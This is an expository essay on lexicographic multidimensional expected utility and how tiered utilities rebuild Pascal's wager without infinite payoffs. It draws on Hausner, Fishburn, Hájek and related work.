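# Lexicographic multidimensional utility as a response to infinite payoffs

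## Why infinite payoffs break expected utility

Lexicographic expected utility is a variant of expected utility theory, the standard account of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. It gives each outcome a list of numbers, in order of importance, instead of a single number. The mathematician Melvin Hausner laid its foundations in 1954, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn extended them in 1971. The standard account has difficulty when one possible outcome seems infinitely better than all the others. The best-known case is Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for belief in God, where the prize is eternal salvation.

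### Lotteries and axioms

Expected utility theory treats every option as a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good the chooser considers it. A lottery's expected utility, or expectation, is found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. According to the theory, a rational person takes an option with the highest expectation. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use the example of a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, the bet has an expectation of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5. Declining has an expectation of 0, so the person should bet.

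This presupposes that outcomes have utilities in the first place. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get them from something more basic, a person's preferences between lotteries, provided that those preferences satisfy certain axioms:

- Ordering: the person can compare any two lotteries, and if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
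- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, keeps their order. If A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C, whatever C may be.
- Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some real-valued mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, each outcome can be assigned one real number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expectation. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, which is arbitrary, as it is for temperature.

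Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Let Amsterdam have utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. To place Bangkok on this scale, one offers the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and varies the chance of Cardiff until the traveller finds the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok for sure. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. If no chance made the two equally good, the method would fail to give Bangkok a utility strictly between 0 and 1.

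### Pascal's wager

Pascal's argument comes from the *Pensées*, a collection of notes that he never finished. It does not aim to prove that God exists. Its conclusion is that a person who does not know should bet on God, where betting means taking up a way of life that fosters belief, and anything short of that counts as betting against. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, reconstructs the argument with three premises. The first is a table of utilities, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for finite numbers of any size:

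| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The second premise is that rationality requires giving God's existence some probability p greater than zero. The third is that rationality requires choosing the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one. Some interpreters replace f₂ with minus infinity to represent damnation. Hájek keeps f₂ finite because Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect.

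The symbol ∞ is not a real number, so the calculation needs rules for it. The usual ones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* also adopts, are that ∞ plus any real number is ∞, and that ∞ times any real number above zero is ∞. The two expectations are then:

Wager for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

Wager against God: p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃ = a finite number

So wagering for God has the higher expected utility for any positive p, whether it is one in a billion or one half. The only exception is a person who assigns p a value of exactly zero, since ∞ × 0 = 0 by convention and the comparison is then between f₁ and f₃.

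Critics have attacked the premises of Pascal's wager from the start. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, an early version of the objection that there are many possible gods to bet on. But the entry ∞ would still cause trouble even if all of Pascal's premises were correct.

### No fair price for a chance of salvation

On a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $1 has utility 1, a lottery that gives a prize of large but finite utility M with probability q, and $0 otherwise, has expected utility q × M. This equals the utility of a sure dollar when q is 1/M. For a prize with utility one million, that probability is one in a million. A larger prize makes the probability smaller, but it stays above zero as long as M is finite, as continuity requires.

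If the prize is salvation, the lottery's expectation is q × ∞ + (1 − q) × 0 = ∞ for any q above zero, and 0 for q = 0. No value of q gives 1, the utility of $1. A person with these utilities prefers salvation to $1 and $1 to $0, but no mixture of salvation and $0 is exactly as good as $1, so continuity fails.

Hájek and Jackson picture a dial that controls the probability of salvation. The gamble stays better than the dollar as the probability falls to a tenth, a millionth and a billionth. When it reaches zero, the gamble becomes worse than the dollar, and the person's valuation of it jumps past every finite amount.

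The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that this sets two of Pascal's premises against each other. The third premise is the rule of maximising expected utility, whose standard foundation includes continuity. The first premise includes an infinite utility, which nobody can have if their preferences satisfy continuity. A defender of Pascal might answer that rationality doesn't require continuity. There is a serious case for that, but giving up continuity is not enough to justify using ∞ as a utility.

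### Betting on God by the toss of a coin

In a mixed strategy, a chance device determines which act someone performs. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and wagers for God on heads and against God on tails. Half of ∞ is still ∞, so this strategy has the same expectation as wagering for God outright.

Suppose p is one tenth and every finite entry in Pascal's table is 20. Wagering against God then has an expectation of 20. The coin toss has an expectation of ½ × ∞ + ½ × 20 = ∞. Wagering for God only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket draw has an expectation of 0.000001 × ∞ + 0.999999 × 20, which is also ∞.

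| Strategy | Chance of salvation | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 1 in 10 | ∞ |
| Wager for God if a coin lands heads | 1 in 20 | ∞ |
| Wager for God if a die lands six | 1 in 60 | ∞ |
| Wager for God if one ticket in a million wins | 1 in 10 million | ∞ |
| Wager against God outright | 0 | 20 |

Hájek credits the core of the objection to Richard Jeffrey, who noted in 1983 that a 99 per cent chance of heaven and a 1 per cent chance have equal expected utility, and to Antony Duff, who used the point against Pascal in 1986. Hájek concludes that the wager is invalid. All three premises could be true and the conclusion false, because wagering for God is only one of many acts that share the highest expected utility.

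The tie extends beyond coins and dice. Someone who ignores the argument and goes for a beer still has some chance of becoming a believer, as does a devil worshipper who tries hard to avoid it. If that chance is above zero, going for a beer and worshipping the devil also have infinite expected utility. Every act is then as good as every other, so the theory gives no guidance.

Hájek defends adding rows to Pascal's table against the objection that this changes the problem. He replies that decision theorists routinely treat mixed strategies as available once the basic acts are, and that Pascal's argument is unsound on either diagnosis. This seems right, because Pascal needed to show that wagering for God beats the alternatives, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is one of them.

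The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an exchange in which Bradley Monton defended the wager differently. If the coin lands tails, the person is back where they started, so if tossing was rational before, it is rational again. Repeated tosses will produce heads sooner or later with probability 1, so the person ends up wagering for God anyway. Robertson replied with a series of dice that have 4 sides, then 9, then 16 and so on, where rolling a one on any of them means wagering for God. The chances shrink so quickly that the probability of ever rolling a one is only one half. Easwaran and Monton restored the guarantee by imagining uncountably many rolls, which they admit nobody could carry out. Even with the guarantee, the reply concerns only where repeated gambles lead, and doesn't answer the objection that the first coin toss and the outright wager have equal expectations.

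A more natural repair is to break the tie. George Schlesinger proposed that when expectations are infinite, one should choose the option with the highest probability of the prize. This ranks the outright wager first in the table above, as Pascal would want. Hájek grants that the principle is plausible but observes that Pascal never appeals to it, and Roy Sorensen has called it ad hoc. It is also incomplete. If two lives offer the same chance of salvation but one includes a lifelong toothache, both have infinite expectation and the principle leaves them tied, though the life without the toothache is plainly better. Breaking this tie would require a third rule that counts finite goods.

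Infinite utility of this kind violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of independence as well as continuity. Wagering for God is better than wagering against, and independence requires that order to hold when each option is mixed 50-50 with wagering for God. The first mixture is just wagering for God, and the second is a coin toss between wagering for and against, so the outright wager should be better than the coin toss. But both have infinite expected utility, so they tie. Giving up continuity is therefore not enough to accommodate infinite utility, because independence fails too.

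### Too many ties, and too much power

Infinite payoffs make too many options equal in expected utility, and they also override every finite payoff. These two problems are easy to confuse.

*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes two problems that infinite values cause in moral theory. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, a finite good deed changes neither total. A theory that ranks acts by these totals therefore ranks ending world hunger and causing a famine equally. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis". Remedies that give infinite goods absolute priority over finite ones can lead to the second problem, fanaticism, in which people must base their decisions on tiny chances of an infinite good.

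Solving the first problem does not solve the second. Baker (2024) shows this in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* using the surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic. If salvation is worth ω, the first infinite one, then half of ω is less than ω, and the coin toss is worth less than the outright wager. But a billionth of ω is still greater than any finite number, so any real-valued chance of salvation, however small, still outweighs every finite payoff.

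Baker also considers the rule of maximising the chance of an infinite good minus the chance of an infinite evil. In one case, two options each bring a near certainty of enormous but finite suffering, with a tiny chance of infinite good and an even tinier chance of infinite evil. A third option guarantees an astronomical but finite good. The rule excludes the third option, and Baker calls this verdict "intuitively intolerable".

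Fanaticism also has a meaning that doesn't involve infinite values. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any modest sure good, there is some good so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. Hájek and Jackson illustrate this with a donation that is certain to save 1,000 people from malaria. A fanatic holds that a one in 10,000 chance of some larger good is worth giving this up for. Saving a billion lives might be such a good, since the expected number of lives saved is then 100,000.

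Infinitarian fanaticism is letting any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, override every finite consideration. A finite payoff, however large, stops outweighing a certain alternative once its probability is low enough, even for a fanatic who maximises expected lives saved. At one in 10 million, the chance of saving a billion lives is worth only 100 lives in expectation, so this fanatic would choose to save 1,000 lives for certain. An infinite payoff would outweigh those 1,000 lives at any probability above zero, and its expected value drops to nothing only at zero, which is the same jump that broke continuity.

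Anyone, including Pascal, would consider the ties a defect, since nobody who longs for salvation is indifferent between a 1 in 10 chance of it and a 1 in 10 million chance. Whether infinite payoffs should override finite ones is harder to judge. Pascal thought they should, writing that where the infinite is at stake, "there is no time to hesitate, you must give all". Bostrom agrees that a person with an infinitely strong preference for heaven would be rational to give up any finite pleasure for the slightest improvement in the odds, at least if refusing the wager offered no infinite good and accepting it could not backfire. He takes the fact that most people would decline on reflection to show that they do not value heaven infinitely.

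Hájek argues that an adequate version of the wager must let salvation override every other utility and must also rank a better chance of salvation above a worse one. Giving salvation a utility of ∞ fails the second requirement. A large finite utility meets it, and could be large enough to persuade everyone who in fact gives God some ordinary positive probability. But a small enough chance of salvation would then be worth some sum of dollars, so salvation would be only very much better than earthly goods, not infinitely better. This leaves the question of whether one good can be infinitely better than another without using the number ∞.

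## Hausner's and Fishburn's theory of ranked utilities

If each outcome has several utilities, ranked by importance, one good can be infinitely better than another without any utility being infinite. Melvin Hausner worked this out in a 1952 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1954 as *Multidimensional Utilities*. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, he started from axioms about preferences between lotteries, but he left out the continuity axiom.

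### Comparing expectations tier by tier

In lexicographic expected utility, each outcome has a utility vector (u₁, u₂, …), a list of numbers with the most important first. Each place in the list is a tier. A lottery's vector lists its expected utility in each tier, calculated with the same probabilities throughout. The better of two lotteries is the one with the higher expected utility in the first tier where their vectors differ, however large the differences in later tiers. Two lotteries are equally good only if their vectors are the same in every tier.

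Take three outcomes: A with the vector (1, 0), B with (0, 1) and Z with (0, 0). A lottery that gives A with probability p, and Z otherwise, has the vector

p × (1, 0) + (1 − p) × (0, 0) = (p, 0).

A lottery that gives A with probability p and Z otherwise has utility (p, 0). It beats B's (0, 1) in the first tier whenever p is above zero, whether p is one half or one in a billion. At p = 0 the lottery is Z, which is worse than B. So A is better than B and B is better than Z, but no mixture of A and Z is exactly as good as B, and continuity fails. This would be true even if B had a second-tier utility of a million.

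Independence still holds. If p is 0.01, the lottery's vector is (0.01, 0), which is better than B's (0, 1). Mixing each 50-50 with B gives (0.005, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the first is still better. In general, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery adds the same vector to both and shrinks the difference between them by a constant factor. They still first differ in the same tier, and the same lottery is ahead there. With a utility of ∞, mixing could erase the difference.

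The utilities in a top tier need not be infinite. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, take an example from the economist John Chipman, in which an investor wants above all to avoid bankruptcy. The first tier is 0 for bankruptcy and 1 for everything else, so its expectation is the probability of staying solvent. The second tier measures wealth. The investor picks the gamble with the lowest risk of bankruptcy, and considers expected wealth only when two gambles carry the same risk of bankruptcy.

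### What Hausner proved

Hausner proved that a person's preferences satisfy ordering and independence if and only if there are utility vectors such that the person always prefers the lottery with the lexicographically greater expectation. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) state the theorem compactly, using vectors with d tiers. If continuity also holds, one tier is enough and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If continuity fails, d is at least 2.

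Someone who gives up continuity but keeps the other axioms must therefore have tiered preferences, although one can also write these preferences with infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic.

In Hausner's theory, the independence axiom must also cover ties. If two lotteries are equally good, mixing each with the same third lottery must leave them equally good. Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) shows that this condition follows from the other standard axioms, including continuity. Hausner did not assume continuity, so he had to assume the condition separately.

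For cases like Pascal's there is a short way to construct the vectors, which Herzberg (2009) sets out in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*. Suppose that preferences among ordinary outcomes satisfy continuity, and that one further outcome is so good that any chance of it beats every ordinary lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies a utility u for the ordinary lotteries. Every other lottery consists of some probability p of the supreme outcome and, failing that, an ordinary lottery y. Its vector is

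(p, (1 − p) × u(y)).

Under this formula, a lottery with a one in ten chance of A, and B otherwise, has utility (0.1, 0.9). The lottery with the higher probability of A always ranks higher, and if those probabilities are equal, the ordinary utility in second place determines the ranking. If another outcome is infinitely better than A, its probability becomes the new first number.

### How many tiers there can be

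With n outcomes, n − 1 tiers are always enough. Suppose there are three outcomes. Their probabilities sum to 1, so any two of them determine the lottery, and each lottery corresponds to a point in a triangle. Lotteries with the same first-tier expectation lie on a straight line, and the second tier ranks the points along each line. Two lotteries that tie in both tiers are the same point, so a third tier is unnecessary.

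Blume and colleagues sketch a general proof along these lines. It starts with the set of all changes in probabilities that lead from a worse lottery to a better one. Independence ensures that adding two such improvements, or scaling one up or down, gives another improvement. A standard theorem of geometry then yields the first tier, a set of utilities that counts no improvement as a loss and at least some as gains. Any improvements that count as zero lie in a space with at least one fewer dimension, where applying the theorem again yields the second tier. The original space has n − 1 dimensions, so the process ends after at most n − 1 rounds.

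This is only an upper limit. *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) describes an investor who ranks gambles by expected return and breaks ties in favor of the lower variance. There are infinitely many possible returns, but two tiers suffice, with x (the return) as the first and −x² as the second. The second tier breaks ties correctly because, when two gambles have the same expected return, the one with the lower variance also has the lower expected square.

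Other preferences over infinitely many outcomes need infinitely many tiers, as Fishburn noted in 1970. Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem with a finite number of tiers, d, for any set of outcomes, which is too strong without a further axiom. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove a version that doesn't require d to be finite. They also show that the tiers can come in any linear order, including orders with no top tier, where every good has another infinitely better than it.

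### Fishburn's construction

Hausner proved that the tiers exist, but in general his proof gives no way to find or count them. Fishburn provided a way in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971), by sorting differences in value by size.

He began with preference intervals. An interval contains every lottery between a better lottery X and a worse lottery Y. It serves as a scale with X at 1 and Y at 0, as Cardiff and Amsterdam did for Bangkok. Without continuity, there may be no mixture of X and Y exactly as good as a given lottery in the interval. But there is always a threshold probability of X above which the mixtures are better than the lottery and below which they are worse. This threshold is the lottery's position on the scale.

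In the example above, any mixture of Z and A with some chance of A beats B, so the threshold for B on the scale from Z to A is 0, the same as for Z. The interval from Z to B therefore has length 0 on this scale, although it has length 1 on its own scale. Fishburn treats two intervals as comparable if both have positive length on the scale of the smallest interval that contains them. This sorts all intervals into classes. If continuity holds, there is only one class.

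Nakamura explains how these classes lead to tiers. Each class covers a region of lotteries, and any two regions are either nested or separate. In the example, the class that contains the interval from Z to A covers every lottery. Its region contains a smaller region for each probability of A below 1, within which lotteries differ only in their chance of B. The nesting is two levels deep, so there are two tiers.

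To guarantee a finite number of tiers, Fishburn assumed that the nesting stops at some depth. Nakamura objects that this assumption is not directly about preferences and replaces it with one that is. The new assumption is roughly that a descending series of goods can have only a limited number of steps if any chance of getting each good, however small, outweighs getting the next one for certain.

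McCarthy and colleagues compare differences in value directly, wherever in the ranking they occur. They define the step from Y up to X as infinitely larger than the step from T up to S if any chance, however small, of getting X instead of Y outweighs a near certainty of getting S instead of T. The resulting classes of differences match the tiers one to one. This defines "infinitely better" solely in terms of a person's preferences between lotteries.

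### What the numbers mean

A person's preferences fix the top tier except for its zero and unit, just as in ordinary expected utility theory. They leave more freedom in the lower tiers. With two tiers, new utilities u₁′ and u₂′ represent the same preferences as u₁ and u₂ exactly when

u₁′ = a × u₁ + b

u₂′ = c × u₂ + k × u₁ + e

where a and c are positive and b, k and e can be any real numbers. The term k × u₁ makes no difference because the second tier matters only when two lotteries tie in the first, and then it adds the same amount to both.

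So A could just as well have the vector (1, 1,000) or (1, −1,000) as (1, 0). There is no fact about how much second-tier value A has compared with Z. Second-tier comparisons make sense only between outcomes or lotteries that have equal first-tier value.

Shakerinava and colleagues use this result to extend the theory to Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated choice in which each act leads to a new state with some probability. If past events do not affect preferences about the future, a simple formula gives the utility vector of a whole sequence step by step. If later rewards count for less, every finite process also has a best policy that depends only on the current state and involves no randomising, as with single-number utilities.

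### Does rationality require continuity?

The theorem makes lexicographic expected utility coherent, but a critic can still insist that a rational person's preferences satisfy continuity. Andrew Critch's essay *VNM expected utility theory* shows how strong this requirement is. Suppose someone prefers immortality to green socks, and green socks to red ones. By continuity, some lottery between immortality and red socks must be worse than green socks for certain. The person must therefore be willing to give up a small chance of immortality to get green socks instead of red. Critch does not think rationality requires this.

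McCarthy and colleagues mention a common example with the stakes reversed. A person might refuse, whatever the odds, to exchange a comfortable life for a gamble that yields either the same life plus a dollar or death by torture. Many people think this refusal is at least permissible. McCarthy and colleagues report that theorists often present continuity as a merely technical condition, and Blume and colleagues similarly suggest that its appeal may be mainly mathematical convenience.

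Fishburn's 1970 book contains the usual reply. In its example, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a gamble on a series of coin flips. If every flip lands heads, the person is executed, and otherwise the person receives $2. Refusing the gamble no matter how many flips there are violates continuity. But with 100 flips, only one of about 10³⁰ possible sequences leads to execution, and many people would accept. They already take larger risks of death when they drive or cross the street, often for small gains.

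This is good evidence that most people do not put survival in a higher tier than money. It does not show that doing so would be irrational. It also has less force against a higher tier for salvation, because a person's willingness to cross the street is little evidence of what they would accept in exchange for a chance of heaven.

Gradual sequences of harms pose a harder problem for anyone who treats some risks as unacceptable at any odds. Imagine a series of harms, each slightly worse than the one before, that starts with losing a dollar and ends with being tortured to death. If each step differs in size from the next by only a finite factor, the whole loss is only finitely many times worse than losing a dollar, and a small enough risk of it is worth taking to save a dollar. Putting torture in a higher tier therefore requires one slight worsening to be infinitely larger than the steps before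 it. That is hard to believe about bodily harm but easier to accept for salvation, where theology has a sharp line between the saved and everyone else.

The jump at probability zero also remains, since a one in a billion chance of A still beats B and a zero chance does not. It seems that two almost equal probabilities should not lead to opposite choices between a gamble and a modest sure good.

This jump is less strange with lexicographic utility than with ∞. As p, the chance of A, falls, the vector (p, 0) moves smoothly towards (0, 0), and each reduction makes the gamble worse. Only the gamble's ranking against lower-tier goods jumps. A similar reversal occurs whenever one consideration has strict priority over another, as for the investor who minimises the risk of ruin. Objecting to the jump therefore means objecting to strict priority itself, which won't persuade somebody who thinks that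 salvation has such priority.

McCarthy and colleagues add a reason to distrust intuitions about continuity in general. Two similar continuity principles seem equally natural. The first is that a preference survives when a small enough chance of anything else is added. The second is that if every mixture of X and Y with some chance of X is better than Z, then Y is at least as good as Z. Given independence, the two principles together imply that any two options are comparable, meaning that one is better or both are equally good. Many philosophers reject that conclusion for goods of very different kinds. The argument will not persuade anyone who accepts full comparability, which Hausner's theorem assumes.

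Critch suggests requiring continuity only for strong preferences, meaning those comparable to the strongest at stake in a given context. Sock colour would then count when only socks and ice cream are at stake, but not when immortality is a possible outcome. A person can have one ordinary utility function for large matters and another for small ones, and use the second to break ties in the first. This is lexicographic expected utility with two tiers. The dispute therefore seems to be partly about which goods a single utility function has to cover, and the case for requiring continuity across all of them looks weak.

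### A cost in games

In the same 1954 volume as Hausner's paper, Robert Thrall concluded that tiered utilities were perfectly satisfactory for game theory. Other authors repeated the claim, and Fishburn believed it until he found counterexamples, which he published in *On the Foundations of Game Theory*. The counterexamples concern zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With ordinary utilities, every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies, possibly mixed, where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

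In Fishburn's first example, one player chooses a row and the other a column. The row player's utilities are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Row 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

If the column player gives Column 1 any positive probability, the row player's best reply is to play Row 1 with certainty, because that maximizes the chance of the top-tier prize. The column player's best reply is then to play only Column 2. But the row player prefers Row 2 when the column player plays Column 2, and the column player then prefers Column 1, which starts the cycle again. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

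The row player doesn't even have a safest strategy. If the row player plays Row 1 with a small positive probability a, the column player must choose Column 2, which leaves the row player with (0, 1 − a). A smaller positive a is always better, but if a is 0, the column player can choose Column 1 and leave the row player with (0, 0). If the top-tier prize were worth a finite M and the lower prize 1, the best a would be 1/(M + 1), or about one in a million when M is a million. For an infinitely better prize, a would have to be greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

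In another example, both players have a safest strategy but there is still no equilibrium. In the top tier, the row player wins if the two numbers match, so both players would toss a fair coin. The second tier gives the row player a small bonus for choosing Row 1. When the column player tosses a fair coin, both rows tie in the top tier, so the bonus breaks the tie and the row player always plays Row 1 instead of randomising. The column player can then win by always playing Column 2.

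Fishburn concluded that game theory without continuity seemed rather barren. Ranked lists later proved useful in games, though mostly as lists of beliefs rather than utilities. Blume and colleagues describe models in which a player starts with one theory of how opponents behave and turns to a second if something happens that the first gave probability zero. These models help rule out implausible equilibria.

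Fishburn's result is a problem for anyone who wants one theory of utility for both individual choice and conflict. It doesn't affect a person who faces fixed probabilities instead of an opponent. Fishburn also shows that a player whose opponent's strategy is fixed always has a best reply, even with tiered utilities and mixed strategies. Pascal's wagerer faces fixed probabilities, since God's existence does not depend on how anyone bets.

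## Pascal's wager with two tiers of value

Hájek rebuilds Pascal's wager without the number ∞ by giving every outcome two values, one earthly and one heavenly. Salvation has a heavenly value of 1 and every other outcome has 0, so a person's heavenly expectation is simply their probability of salvation. Heavenly value is the top tier, although Hájek writes the earthly value first. With the top tier first, the table is:

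| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | (1, e₁) | (0, e₂) |
| Wager against God | (0, e₃) | (0, e₄) |

Here e₁ to e₄ are amounts of earthly value. If God exists with probability p, the expectations are:

Wager for God: (p, p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₂)

Wager against God: (0, p × e₃ + (1 − p) × e₄)

Wagering for God is better whenever p is above zero, whatever the earthly values are. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide gets the average of the two vectors, with p/2 in the top tier. That is better than wagering against God but worse than wagering for God outright. In general, a strategy that leads to wagering for God with probability q has a top-tier expectation of q × p.

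In the earlier example, p was one tenth and every finite payoff was 20. With salvation valued at ∞, the first four strategies below all tied.

| Strategy | Expectation |
|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | (1/10, 20) |
| Wager for God if a coin lands heads | (1/20, 20) |
| Wager for God if a die lands six | (1/60, 20) |
| Wager for God if one ticket in a million wins | (1/10,000,000, 20) |
| Wager against God outright | (0, 20) |

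The theory now gives the order Pascal wanted without a separate rule for breaking ties. It also ranks the life with a lifelong toothache below the same life without it. If the toothache lowers earthly value from 20 to 15, the life with it has value (1/10, 15) instead of (1/10, 20).

Hájek and Jackson raise the difficulty that perhaps nobody can simply wager for God, and the most anyone can do is try or intend to. The two-tier version can handle this, because trying to wager is one more act with some chance of leading to salvation. The best act is the one with the highest such chance.

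### What a critic must now reject

Lexicographic expected utility makes the wager valid. A person who accepts the payoff table, a positive probability that God exists, and the ranking of the tiers must wager for God, unless they reject the theory's ordering or independence axioms.

One can still dispute the table. If a forgiving God saves everyone, both acts have p in the top tier, and the choice between them depends on earthly value. The same is true if a convinced atheist gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero, since both acts then have 0 in the top tier. Hájek doubts that assigning this probability is irrational.

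The ranking of the tiers is the premise most open to objection. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, points out that calling salvation infinitely better than earthly goods already presupposes preferring any chance of salvation to any earthly good. The calculation therefore cannot give anyone that preference, only show that a person who has it is consistent. Bartha thinks that showing this is the real task for a defender of Pascal.

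A defender could reply that salvation is that much better, and that people who would trade a tiny chance of it for a comfortable life are mistaken about its value. But this is a claim about what is good, which decision theory cannot establish.

### Two gods

The best-known objection to Pascal's table is that it leaves out other gods. If salvation is worth ∞ and a second god also offers it, wagers on the two gods tie. If each god also inflicts infinitely bad damnation on the other's followers, both expectations become ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The two-tier version avoids this because its heavenly values are ordinary numbers.

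Suppose a person thinks one god has a 0.02 probability of existing and a rival god 0.01, and each god would save only its own followers. If both heavens have a top-tier value of 1, following the first god has a top-tier expected value of 0.02 and following the second has 0.01, so the more probable god is the better bet.

Now suppose the heavens are worth 1 and 3, so that a one in three chance of the better heaven, with no heaven otherwise, has the same top-tier value as the lesser heaven for certain. The top-tier expectations are 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for the more probable god and 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 for the less probable one, so wagering on the less probable god is better. The two wagers would tie on this tier if the better heaven were worth 2.

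Adding damnation can change the result again. The last column below supposes that each god also sends everyone else to a hell worth −1.

| Top-tier expectation | Heavens worth 1 and 1 | Heavens worth 1 and 3 | Heavens worth 1 and 3, with hells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for the first god | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Wager for the rival | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Wager for neither | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |

With these hells, worshipping either god has the same value in the top tier. The choice between them then depends on earthly considerations, such as which religion is less demanding.

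Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, work through a larger case in which a fictional agent named Peter chooses among eight worldviews. They compare eternal afterlives by their happiness or suffering per year, so afterlives of only 10,000 or 100 trillion years make no difference in the long run. Peter gives atheism a probability of 0.5, yet it ties for last place. The winner is one of three religions to which he gives a probability of 0.03, and it beats the other two because its hell is twice as harsh in the example.

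Atheism can also be the better choice. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) describes a case in which Zeus saves his followers and damns everyone else, Athena saves everyone, and Apollo saves atheists and damns the rest. The paper uses infinite numbers, but the case works equally well with tiers if heaven is worth 1 and hell −1 on the top tier. If Zeus, Athena and Apollo have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, following Zeus has a top-tier expectation of 0.7 and atheism has −0.1. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, following Zeus has 0.1 and atheism has 0.3.

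Pascal's argument was supposed to spare people from weighing the evidence for religion. Chen and Rubio conclude that it cannot do this once several possible gods are considered. The two-tier version has the same limitation, and it also requires people to compare heavens, about which there is even less evidence.

### Whether salvation is still the best thing possible

Hájek has a different objection to his own reconstruction, which is that it does not fit Pascal's view of salvation. Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity changes nothing, and that whoever wins the wager gains everything. Hájek takes him to mean that nothing could be better than salvation. A large finite utility does not fit this, because there is always a larger one. The surreal number ω does not fit either, since ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω² is infinitely greater.

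He finds the two-tier version less vulnerable. An extra earthly good improves salvation from (1, e) to (1, e + 1), but only in the lower tier. Nothing can raise the top tier, because 1 is the maximum heavenly value.

Hájek then extends the objection by asking why God would have stopped at two tiers of value. With a third tier above the others, salvation would be worth (0, 1, e), and salvation plus one unit of the new good would be worth (1, 1, e). The new good would outweigh salvation as completely as salvation outweighs earthly goods.

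Hájek concludes that every version of the wager faces a dilemma. Pascal needs the value of salvation to stay the same when something is added to it, and to fall when the probability of salvation falls. The number ∞ meets only the first requirement, which makes the argument invalid. The repaired versions meet only the second, which leaves salvation far from the best thing possible. Hájek also considers whether human happiness might have a limit, so that any greater reward would be wasted. He replies that one could then ask why God did not create people with a higher limit.

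Jackson and Rogers reply that this is a problem for Pascal's theology, not for the rebuilt wager. Hájek and Jackson present the disagreement as a choice between two claims: that a 0.9 chance of salvation is better than a 0.1 chance, and that salvation is the best thing possible. Jackson and Rogers find the first much more plausible and would give up the second. Their choice seems right for anyone deciding how to bet, since a bettor has to compare only the prizes on offer, but it will not satisfy a reader who wants to defend what Pascal himself believed.

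It is also doubtful that a possible third tier makes salvation any less good. Chen and Rubio argue that utilities only represent preferences, so a larger number does not show that any good corresponds to it. Likewise, adding a new top tier does not show that any good belongs there, since one can enter 0 in it for every outcome without changing any preference. To outweigh salvation, the third tier would have to contain some possible good, and Hájek has not described one.

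Bartha considers this kind of reply unfaithful to Pascal, who thought salvation absolutely unsurpassable. In *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, Herzberg (2011) is less sure that Pascal's theology requires this. The New Testament describes different rewards in heaven, and a saved person might be happier still if the people they loved were saved too.

### Two attempts to escape the dilemma

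Herzberg nevertheless constructs a scale that meets both of Hájek's requirements. It contains the real numbers, an infinite value I for salvation, and every fraction of I, such as ½I. Adding a real number to I or to any fraction of it changes nothing, so I + 1 = I. But ½I is less than I, so the coin toss is worth less than the outright wager.

This shows that the combination is possible, but earthly value no longer counts once there is any chance of salvation. A one in ten chance of salvation is worth 0.1I with or without the toothache, so the earlier tie returns. Independence also fails, because mixing two unequal earthly goods with salvation produces mixtures of equal value. Herzberg can therefore derive the scale from a person's preferences only if the person is indifferent between all outcomes other than salvation. Two tiers avoid these problems by keeping earthly value in second place.

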